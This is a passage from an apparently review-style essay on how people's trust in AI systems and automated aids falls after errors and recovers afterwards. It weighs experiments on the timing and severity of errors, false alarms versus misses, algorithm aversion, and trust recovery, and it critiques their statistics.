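| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If five people each lose 50 points of trust suddenly, each after a different error, their average trust falls by ten points per error. The average would fall the same way if all five lost trust gradually, ten points after every error. A designer deciding when to show a warning would want to know which group she had. A warning after the third error would reach everyone in the gradual group while they still had some trust left. In the sudden group, it would come too late for three people and before the other two had lost any trust.

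The two groups differ in the spread of their ratings. After three errors, everyone in the gradual group is at 50, while everyone in the sudden group is at 30 or 80. Researchers could also align each person's ratings by her largest drop instead of by error number. Because random variation gives everyone a largest drop, they would need to check that the drops are bigger than those in data simulated with smoothly declining trust and noisy ratings.

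Published results seldom allow such comparisons, but some show a wide spread. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, the losses of trust after a wrong recommendation had standard deviations of 4.2 to 4.6 points, about as large as the average loss. Some people must therefore have barely reacted, while others lost far more trust than average. The researchers also excluded data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a routine way to remove careless answers but could also remove a genuine collapse in trust.

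The betting experiment's methods are no better at showing whether trust falls gradually or abruptly. Its graphs show smooth cubic curves through the average bets, which would round off a sudden drop. Its estimates of the change in bets come from a model with a steady trend and a single step after question 15, so they measure the size of that step without testing whether the bets fell all at once.

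### What would count as a collapse

To test whether trust collapses abruptly, researchers could look for a threshold at which one more small error reduces trust far more than the errors before it. This would be better evidence than a large drop after a large failure, which Lee and Moray's equation produces without a breaking point. Researchers could also look for *hysteresis*, in which trust takes a different path down than up. For example, a user might keep trusting a chatbot as its accuracy slips from 90% to 75%, stop trusting it at 70%, and still not trust it when its accuracy climbs back to 80%.

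None of the experiments described so far was designed to test for either pattern. To find a threshold, researchers would have to add errors in small steps and track each person's trust throughout. The betting experiment varied the number of errors, but each number was tested on a different group. If each person's trust falls abruptly but at a different threshold, the group averages will still change smoothly, as they do for the five people in the table.

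The hidden Markov model of Li and colleagues comes closer to showing that trust changes abruptly, since it predicted individual choices better than a model of gradual change did. But each choice was either to accept or to reject advice, so people's choices would switch abruptly even if their trust changed slowly.

Biswas and colleagues included a threshold among 18 models they fitted to individual sequences of reports. In this model, a person keeps her old report until the Bayesian estimate is far enough from it, then jumps to the estimate. A rule like this also produces mild hysteresis, meaning that the same estimate can go with different reports depending on whether it is falling or rising. Say the quiz writer starts at 80 and changes her report only when the estimate is at least ten points away. When the estimate slips to 75 she still reports 80, and when it reaches 69 she drops to 69.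 If it then climbs back to 75, she goes on reporting 69.

Among the models that generate a whole sequence of reports from the feedback, the threshold model fitted best in only 33 of 656 sequences (5%). This count is unreliable because ten trials are too few to identify the model. When the researchers simulated people who followed the threshold rule exactly, their method identified the correct model only 48% of the time. In a wider comparison, a "changepoint" model fitted best in 101 sequences, but it describes a change in how strongly someone responds to evidence, which doesn't imply a sudden loss of trust.

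A difference in trust between people who have seen an aid get worse and people who have seen it improve can look like hysteresis when it only reflects a long memory. Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% for one group and rises from 50% to 100% for another, in ten-point steps of equal length. By the end of the 70% step, the first group has seen an average accuracy of 85% and the second an average of 60%. If people trust the aid according to its whole record, the first group will trust it much more, even though the aid is now equally accurate for both and nobody's trust has fallen abruptly.

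Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used this schedule with 80 people, who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. Participants learned the right answer after each of the 300 trials, so they could see the aid's errors. Those who started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout. Yet average trust did not change significantly in either group, even when a perfect aid became no better than chance. First impressions seem to have mattered more than later failures.

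Even this effect of the starting point is uncertain. The researchers' test has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 people, which suggests they counted repeated ratings by the same person as separate evidence and so overstated the strength of the result. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* used the same schedule and found no difference in trust between the groups, but its participants received no feedback and answered before they saw the advice.

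Raeth and Reising built a form of hysteresis into their model of pilots' trust by capping how far trust could recover and lowering the cap as faults, poor performance and danger accumulated. But they ran the model on imaginary missions and didn't fit it to pilots' ratings, so the cap remains an assumption.

A stronger test would give two groups different histories and then the same accuracy for a long time. If the difference between them came only from memory, it should shrink as new evidence accumulates. The betting experiment has this structure, since every group returned to the same kind of answers after its bad run. The gap in bets between the control group and each of the five other groups did not shrink. For people who had seen five bad answers, the gap was 1.2 cents up to question 40 and 1.5 cents afterwards, and for those who had seen one, it stayed at 0.4 cents. This is some evidence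 of a lasting change, though all five comparisons depend on the same 39 people in the control group.

It is also unclear what "lasting" means in an experiment that took 6.7 minutes on average. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee write that researchers have assumed trust converges over time within a team that uses the same automation, but that their studies typically last only hours or days. They suggest that on longer missions, such as deep space exploration, small disturbances could instead send trust towards different end points. In a short experiment, such a permanent split would be hard to distinguish from a gap that was closing slowly.

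## Which visible errors cost the most trust

Two visible errors can reduce people's trust in an AI by different amounts even when they are equally good evidence about its accuracy. Researchers have mostly compared errors by when they happen, how serious they are, how easy the task was, and whether the system raised a false alarm or missed something real.

### Early and late errors

Under the Bayesian benchmark, an error lowers trust most when the user has little experience of the system. If the quiz writer starts at 80% with a prior strength of 10, a wrong first answer lowers her estimate by 7 points, but a wrong answer after 13 right ones lowers it by only 4. After 14 answers with one error, her estimate is the same whether the error came first or last.

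Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found a similar pattern in people's behaviour. Their 208 participants each evaluated 14 legal cases, before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust ratings fell significantly after both early and late errors, and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. Kahr's later thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds that some first experiences can lead people to rely on the system too much or too little for a while.

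In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either a military operator or a social media moderator, and showed each person 14 images that an AI had labelled. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and then saw the correct one. Depending on the group, the AI made one mistake on the first image, one on the last, one somewhere in between, or none. Average trust was 3.11 out of 5 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. The gap was small, but wider for serious mistakes (2.98 against 2.72).

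Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image. People who saw the mistake on the last image therefore rated the AI straight after it failed, while people who saw it on the first image had since watched 13 correct answers. This difference alone can reverse the result. Imagine a user who gives most weight to recent answers. Her trust starts at 80 out of 100. Each right answer moves it a fifth of the way towards 100, and each wrong answer moves it a fifth of the way towards 0. She sees 14 answers, one of them wrong:

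| | Error on the first answer | Error on the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Points of trust lost at once | 16 | 20 |
| Average trust over the 14 answers | 88 | 93 |
| Trust at the end | 98 | 79 |

Two researchers can both measure a user's trust correctly and still disagree about whether early or late errors are worse. The one who averages trust over the session will conclude that early errors are worse, while the one who asks only at the end will conclude that late errors are much worse.

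In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues argued that a rating given after a run with a robot hides how trust changed during the run and gives too much weight to the first and last things a person remembers. When they tracked trust during the run, they found losses after early drops in reliability that the later ratings concealed. Studies may therefore disagree about how the timing of an error affects trust because they asked people at different points, as Ebinger and colleagues' comparison of two earlier studies also suggested.

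In an earlier robot experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) placed periods of low reliability at different points in a run. These drops in reliability changed participants' trust, as well as when and how often they switched between the robot's levels of autonomy. But participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so some of the trust they lost may reflect how well they thought they had coped with the failure.

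The time of measurement doesn't explain every disagreement. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Luebbers and others in which a robot's failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure did, which fits their own result. They also cite one by Rossi and others in which severe errors at the start did more damage than those at the end.

The results for reliance are more consistent. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), the timing of errors affected how much people relied on an algorithm, but not when users had more control over how to use its predictions. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title appears to summarise the same research, reports that early errors were more damaging than later ones. Control might help because it lets users give a prediction some weight instead of having to accept or reject it entirely.

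In an experiment that the Berlin University Alliance published as a conference abstract in 2025, people rated an AI as less trustworthy if its error came late than if it came early, but they relied on its advice about equally in both cases. The researchers suspected that many participants hadn't noticed the errors. None of these experiments found that late errors reduce reliance more than early ones do.

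### Serious errors and high stakes

To decide which mistakes counted as serious, Freel and colleagues first asked 117 other people to judge 30 candidate errors. All the errors were false alarms, in which the AI labelled something harmless as dangerous. Average trust in the main experiment was as follows:

| Group | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error in between | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
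| Serious error | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The researchers assigned some people to a "serious" or "minor" condition in which the AI never made a mistake. Since none of these people saw an error, the gap between their averages of 3.40 and 3.26 is probably chance, and it shows how much averages in this experiment can vary. Compared with their combined average of about 3.33, a serious error lowered trust by roughly 0.6 points on the last image, 0.35 on the first and 0.3 in between. A minor error lowered it by less than 0.1 points wherever it came.

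One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Three of the 12 statements in the trust questionnaire were about negative consequences, risk and the need for caution. Someone who has just seen a dangerous mistake can reasonably answer those differently from someone who has seen a trivial one, even if both think the AI is equally accurate. The questionnaire therefore combines how often people expect the AI to fail with how much harm they expect from a failure.

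The evidence that *late* serious errors are especially harmful is weaker than it looks in the table. The effect of timing differed significantly between serious and minor errors when the analysis included people who saw no error (p = 0.005), but not when it excluded them (p = 0.08). Severity and timing each still had a significant effect without them.

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgive serious errors less in a military setting than on social media. In the military groups, a serious error on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with one no-error group and 0.81 compared with the other. In the social media groups, the drops were 0.55 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons.

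But a significant drop in one setting and a non-significant drop in the other don't show that the settings differ. A direct test found no sign that the combined effect of severity and timing depended on the setting (p = 0.58). With only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Higher stakes may well make people less forgiving, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

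There is more evidence for the effect of severity itself. In the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when it led someone to give up a right answer. Freel and colleagues also cite Rossi and others, who found that trust in a companion robot fell most when its mistakes had severe consequences. In Freel's experiment, participants learned of every minor error, but their trust barely changed. This is evidence against other researchers' proposal that any noticeable error reduces trust by about the same amount, however serious it is.

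### Errors on easy tasks

A serious error can also be absurd, and the absurdity may itself reduce trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this in two experiments in which people used an automated aid to look for targets. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and the researchers also varied whether the mistakes were misses or false alarms.

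In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on *difficult* trials than people who had seen it fail only on difficult ones. The errors on easy trials led them to reject help where they were most likely to need it. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall.

When people see a failure on an easy task, they expect failures on harder ones. If a person can't spot a target in plain view, she is unlikely to spot a well-hidden one. If a chatbot tells the quiz writer that Paris is the capital of Spain, she will probably doubt what it says about an obscure treaty. This inference works when judging people because they mostly find the same things hard. It can fail for machines, because how hard a task is for a machine may have nothing to do with how hard it is for people.

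Errors on easy tasks may reduce trust more than errors on difficult ones partly because people can recognise them without being told. An error on a difficult task may look like a good answer, so people could trust an aid too much if it fails only on difficult tasks.

Today's language models still make mistakes that look absurd to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. One criterion for choosing questions was "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure had to seem absurd given what else the model can do.

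The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. So a user may see a chatbot answer one question correctly and then fail on a nearly identical one. If a chatbot is 97% accurate and its errors are independent, someone who asks it 20 such questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

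Those failure rates are probably higher than users would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96% on a harder set of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 11%. Stronger models have come out since.

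A user who generalises from such failures, as Madhavan's participants did, could make a serious mistake. Kelly and colleagues point out that leading models also reach gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust should be specific to a function. If a model miscounts coffee mugs, she has good reason to check what it says about pictures, but much less reason to doubt its code.

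These two studies don't show whether chatbot users generalise too far. Kelly and colleagues tested models, not their users, and Madhavan and colleagues' participants used a target-detection aid long before chatbots were common. People who use a chatbot every day may have learned that it can be very good at one thing and poor at another.

### False alarms and misses

A system that looks for problems can fail in two ways. Suppose the quiz writer has an archive of 1,000 quiz answers, 100 of which are wrong, and asks a chatbot to flag the wrong ones. If it flags a right answer, that is a *false alarm*. If it passes over a wrong answer, that is a *miss*. The table compares two chatbots that each make 50 mistakes, and so are both 95% accurate:

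| Chatbot's mistakes | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 100 of 150 (67%) | 850 of 850 (100%) |
| 50 misses | 50 of 50 (100%) | 900 of 950 (95%) |

If a chatbot flags some correct answers but misses no mistakes, a user should check each flag before changing an answer, but doesn't need to check the unflagged answers. If it misses some mistakes but flags only wrong answers, she can act on every flag, but should look for mistakes among the unflagged answers. A single rating of how much she trusts the chatbot can't capture this difference, because the right amount of trust depends on whether it flagged the answer.

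False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the first chatbot flagged all 10 but still raised 50 false alarms, only 10 of its 60 flags (17%) would be right. A user who started ignoring its flags would be right to ignore most of them, but would also miss the real errors.

Researchers who study alarms use *compliance* to mean acting on an alarm and *reliance*, in a narrower sense than usual, to mean taking no action while the system is silent. If people responded like the ideal quiz writer, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance in this sense.

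Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of misses and false alarms on 32 students who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only how far the students trusted that nothing was wrong when the aid was silent. False alarms reduced both that trust and the students' response to alarms, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did.

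False alarms may reduce trust more than misses partly because they are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts the user, who investigates and finds nothing wrong. A miss produces no alert, so she may learn of it only if she was already checking or if the problem later causes harm. If two systems make the same number of mistakes, she may therefore notice more of them from the one that raises false alarms.

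This might also explain why Madhavan and colleagues found that false alarms and misses had similar effects. Their participants had to look for a target on every trial, whatever the aid recommended, so they could notice both kinds of mistake. A busy operator who looks up only when an alarm sounds is much less likely to notice a miss.

Freel and colleagues cite work by Kocielnik and others suggesting that people's tolerance of false alarms depends heavily on how bad they think it would be to ignore a real one. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but most people would prefer it to one that misses a fire. Freel and colleagues left misses out of their own experiment, so it can't show whether missing a weapon would have reduced trust in the AI more than labelling a harmless object as one.

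### How well the findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that serious errors reduce trust more than minor ones, which researchers have found with image classifiers, recognition aids and robots. Kahr and colleagues found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, and *When Algorithms Err* reports the same result, but the Berlin experiment found no difference. More than one experiment has found lower ratings after late errors than after early ones, but Rossi and others found the reverse.

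In two experiments, errors on easy tasks did especially large damage to trust, but Madhavan and colleagues ran both and used the same kind of task. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms also reduce people's trust in a system when it gives no alarm. This agrees with a trend they saw in earlier research, but their experiment was small. Only one experiment, by Freel and colleagues, supports the claim that a serious error in a military setting does the most harm when it comes last, and it found no significant difference between the military and social media settings.

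## Whether people punish an AI's mistakes more than a person's

Suppose a friend and a chatbot each give the quiz writer the same wrong date. If she keeps asking the friend for dates but gives up on the chatbot, she may be holding it to a stricter standard. *Algorithm aversion* is a preference for a person over an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five experiments testing whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this preference.

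### The forecasting experiments

In three of the experiments, the task was to predict how well business students had done on their course, using details from their applications. In the other two, it was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model did both tasks using the same information, and people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for students and 90% to 97% larger for airline passengers.

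In four of the experiments, one group saw the model's practice forecasts and how accurate they were, another saw a person's, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine a cash bonus. The person was the participant making the choice in three of these experiments and an earlier participant in the fourth.

In all four, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, and most of them bet on the person instead. Seeing the person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person. The last column of the table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. Its figures are estimates from the reported test statistics, and they assume that about half of the people compared chose the model.

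| Task | Alternative to the model | How much larger people's practice errors were | Drop in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Own forecasts | 15% | About 41 points |
| Students | Another person's forecasts | 15% | About 24 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 97% | About 13 points |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Own forecasts | 90% | About 16 points |

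The effect was largest where the model's lead was smallest. In the first student experiment, the model would have earned people an average of $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38, so betting on themselves was a mistake but not a costly one. (The student experiments took place in a laboratory and the airline ones online, which may also have affected the results.)

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only these people, the effect remained significant in three of the four experiments but not in the smaller airline one (p = 0.11). They had also seen weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear effect.

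### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error shocks them, whereas they expect other people to make mistakes and learn from them. Researchers call the belief about machines the *perfect automation schema*.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who had this explanation also relied on the aid more.

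The explanation may have helped by making an error look like a known limitation instead of a sign that the aid was broken. If the quiz writer knows that her chatbot confuses two calendars, a wrong date from the 1580s gives her little reason to doubt its other answers. But an explanation could also raise trust in an aid that doesn't deserve it. Because the advice came from a machine, we can't tell from these results whether the students would have forgiven a human adviser sooner.

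Dietvorst and colleagues asked people directly how well they expected each forecaster to do. The table compares people who had seen no forecasts with people who had seen only the forecaster in question:

| Estimate | Had seen no forecasts | Had seen that forecaster | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank exactly right (of 50) | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly right themselves (of 50) | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
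| Model's student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Their own student forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |

People expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the airline task, seeing the model's results halved their expectations of it, and seeing their own results halved their expectations of themselves. In the student task, expectations fell by 39% for the model and 27% for themselves. In both tasks, people who had seen the model's results still overestimated it, but by less than people who hadn't. Their lower opinion of the model was therefore more accurate, and their mistake was betting on a worse forecaster.

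The belief that a person was more likely to get a forecast exactly right doesn't fully explain why people bet on a person. Every group that judged both forecasters' chances thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. In the larger airline experiment, even among people who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

Some evidence supports the idea that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice, with averages of 3.6 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. But these questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the answers explained people's bets. In the student experiments, participants received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

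### Preferring algorithms before seeing them fail

In other experiments, people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*). According to Han and Ko (2025, *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*), this held for visual estimates, geopolitical forecasts, business predictions and social judgements.

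The two findings are compatible if people prefer algorithms until they see them make mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that researchers had cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

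Researchers also disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that may be better. Under the second definition, researchers can find aversion without showing participants an error.

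The choice of measure can also affect whether a study finds aversion to algorithms. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants agreed with advice from an algorithm as often as with advice from a person, but took longer to accept it.

Han and Ko cite a review of 80 studies, which found that people's aversion to algorithms depends on the algorithm, the person, the task and the wider setting. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work by Renier and others in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans after an error, regardless of how serious it was.

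### The same mistake from a person and a machine

To show that people punish machines more, an experiment has to compare how much trust in a person and trust in a machine drop after the same error. Suppose an error lowers someone's trust in a friend from 80 to 60 and her trust in a chatbot from 70 to 50. She trusts the chatbot less afterwards, but she has punished both equally, since her trust in each fell by 20 points.

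Han and Ko's experiments in South Korea used a similar design. In the first, 189 people read identical investment advice that came either from certified experts with over ten years' experience or from an AI adviser. They trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 against 4.44 out of 7).

In the second experiment, 294 people received advice in three rounds, again from either human experts or an AI. For about two thirds of them, the advice in the second round was wrong, and they learned that the fund they had chosen had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of the group whose adviser was right every time. But the falls in trust, satisfaction and intention to keep using the adviser did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers.

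Han and Ko's comparison of human and AI advisers doesn't support their conclusion that trust in AI has a "heightened error sensitivity" that sets it apart from trust between people. The wrong advice had a large effect on how trust changed over the rounds (a partial eta squared of 0.141, where 0 means no effect), but whether the adviser was human or AI barely altered that effect (0.006). With about 50 people in each of six groups, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The investments were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice.

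*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a Delft master's thesis (Guo, 2026), found that trust fell more after a human teammate's mistake than after a robot's. Forty people built figures from blocks, following spoken instructions from either a human teammate or a robot called Navel. The instructions were correct in the first round. In the second, the teammate gave a wrong instruction and then admitted it. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful. The instructions in that round were correct.

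| Rating | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely on the teammate | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
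| Willingness to rely on the teammate | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the human and 0.33 for the robot. But ratings of the teammates' competence, which the mistake called into question most directly, fell by similar amounts (2.01 for the human and 1.80 for the robot). Most of the difference came from the other two ratings, benevolence and willingness to rely on the teammate. People rated the robot as more benevolent after its mistake, perhaps because it had just admitted fault or because they were getting used to it. Their willingness to rely on the human started much higher than for the robot and fell to the same level.

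Trust in the robot ended above its starting point, while trust in the human ended slightly below. Guo describes the human's recovery as incomplete, but the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was small, and all the participants were 18 to 27 years old and from the researcher's extended personal network. Friends of the researcher and her sister played the human teammate. Guo also cites experiments by Alarcon and others in which people lost equal amounts of trust in human and robot teammates.

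### Why the results differ

Higher initial expectations of AI could explain much of the disagreement. Under the Bayesian benchmark, someone who expects more of an adviser loses more trust after the same failure. Suppose the quiz writer expects her chatbot to be right 95% of the time and her friend 80%, both with a prior strength of 10. Each then gives her five right answers and five wrong ones. Applying the same rule to both, she lowers her estimate for the chatbot by 22.5 points, to 72.5%, and her estimate for the friend by 15 points, to 65%.

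The Delft ratings fit this pattern. Competence ratings for the human and the robot started level and fell by similar amounts. Willingness to rely on the human started higher than willingness to rely on the robot, and fell further. In the 2015 experiments, expectations of the model started higher than expectations of the human, and fell further.

But a higher starting point can't explain why people then chose the worse forecaster. In the example, the quiz writer still rates the chatbot above her friend after seeing the same record from both. Similarly, the 2015 participants who had seen both forecasters in the first student experiment expected 37% of the model's forecasts to be within 5 percentiles, compared with 32% of their own, but most still bet on their own.

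Firmer beliefs about people could reverse the order. If the quiz writer has known her friend for years and holds her 80% estimate with a prior strength of 100, the same ten answers lower it only to 77%, which puts the friend ahead of the chatbot. Holding the firmer belief about the person could be sensible for an old friend and a new chatbot, but it is harder to defend for the 2015 participants, who had no such record when forecasting airline traffic.

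People may also favour their own judgement. Participants in the 2015 experiments bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own. Yet among people who were equally confident in the model and the person, most chose the person. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A wish to keep some control would explain this, and that wish has little to do with forgiving people more readily than machines.

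The 2015 design also makes it hard to separate the effect of an error from the effect of who made it. No participant saw a model that made no errors, and the human's errors were usually larger than the model's. Han and Ko made a fairer comparison by giving people the same advice and the same failure under both labels, and they found no reliable difference in trust or intentions. However, they did not measure choices between a person and a machine, which provided the clearest evidence of aversion in 2015.

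Finally, people's beliefs about machines may have changed since 2015. People who have often caught chatbots making mistakes are unlikely to expect perfection from the next one, so an error should surprise them less. In Guo's experiment, people rated the robot's competence no higher than the human's even before the mistake, contrary to the perfect automation schema. People may also now accept AI advice on subjects they once reserved for humans. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, about 60% preferred an AI's ethical advice to a human expert's.

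Chatbots also give advice through conversation, unlike a statistical model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* notes that a conversation gives users more evidence of an adviser's competence than a forecast alone, but also more chances to be swayed by rhetoric or appeals to authority. Changes in users' beliefs and changes in the technology could therefore produce the same result. To separate them, researchers could repeat the 2015 experiments with the original statistical models and compare heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use chatbots.

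## Whether trust returns when the system works well again

If an AI system works well after a mistake, trust in it should recover even if nobody apologises or explains. The number of right answers needed to undo one error is p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the accuracy the user expected. A user who expected 80% accuracy needs four right answers, and one who expected 95% needs 19. Results in experiments have ranged from full recovery within minutes to a loss of trust that lasted until the end of the session.

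### Full recovery in a driving simulator

Ebinger and colleagues provide the most detailed record of recovery. In the last of three simulated drives, their 40 participants used an automated car that twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The swerves came early in the 33 km route for half of the participants and late for the rest.

Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.63), especially because the drop varied widely from person to person. In the early group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. The researchers concluded that it recovered fully.

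That conclusion rests on only the 20 people in the early group. At the speed limit of 130 km/h, they had about 11 minutes of normal driving after the second swerve, while the late group had about three. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small, lasting loss of trust.

Drivers watched the road more when the car failed, and their monitoring returned to normal about as quickly as it had risen, but trust took longer to return than to fall. Ebinger and colleagues suggest that trust returns slowly because drivers must first work out what the failure means. But the benchmark also predicts slow recovery for anyone who thought the car highly reliable. The researchers couldn't tell whether monitoring adapts faster than trust, because they averaged monitoring over one-minute periods but took trust ratings at single moments.

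The car left its lane twice within about five kilometres, so drivers whose trust had fully recovered ten minutes later may have trusted it too much. The researchers had told them nothing about the system's limitations, and only its later behaviour suggested that it would stay in its lane.

### Slower recovery with a language model

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

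Trust dropped immediately and then recovered along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of right answers adds the same amount of trust. Going from 8 right answers to 16 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2.

Trust recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, partly because the reliability question was about a single answer and the trust question was about the model. A participant who recognises that the tenth answer is right can call it reliable even if the third was wrong, but her trust in the model should take account of all ten.

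Participants' comments expressed lasting distrust, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust. The ratings don't show that the damage is permanent, because only 17 answers followed the error and trust was still recovering. Under the benchmark, 17 right answers make up for one error only for people who expected the model to be right at most 94% of the time, so anyone who expected more should still have trusted it less at the end than at the start. The experiment also can't show that early errors are worse than late ones, since everyone saw the error on the same question.

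The study also does not isolate the effect of good performance, because every participant received one of three measures meant to help restore trust, such as confidence scores. Trust recovered equally under all three, so the AI's correct answers may account for most of the recovery, but the study had no comparison group without such a measure.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, came closer to isolating it. Participants played a firefighting game with a robot partner, whose help they needed with some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. For 19 players, its only message was "I'm busy", and it became available again after 30 seconds. Their average trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 out of 10, then recovered to 6.2 by the last rating, about half of what was lost. But a refusal isn't quite an error, and it may make people doubt the robot's willingness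 to help more than its ability.

### Why the recoveries differ

The table compares these results with those from the legal-advice experiment by Kahr and colleagues and the main betting experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*.

| Experiment | People | What went wrong | What followed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | 20 | Two swerves | About 11 minutes of normal driving | Full |
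| Kahr and colleagues | 208 | Wrong advice early or late in 14 cases | The remaining cases | Rapid, for both trust and reliance |
| Webb and colleagues | 19 | One unexplained refusal | The second half of a 20-minute game | About half |
| Martell and colleagues | 68 | One wrong answer | 17 right answers | Slow, with lasting distrust in comments |
| *A Diachronic Perspective* | 30 | Five confidently wrong answers | 45 answers, about 70% of them right | None in the size of bets |

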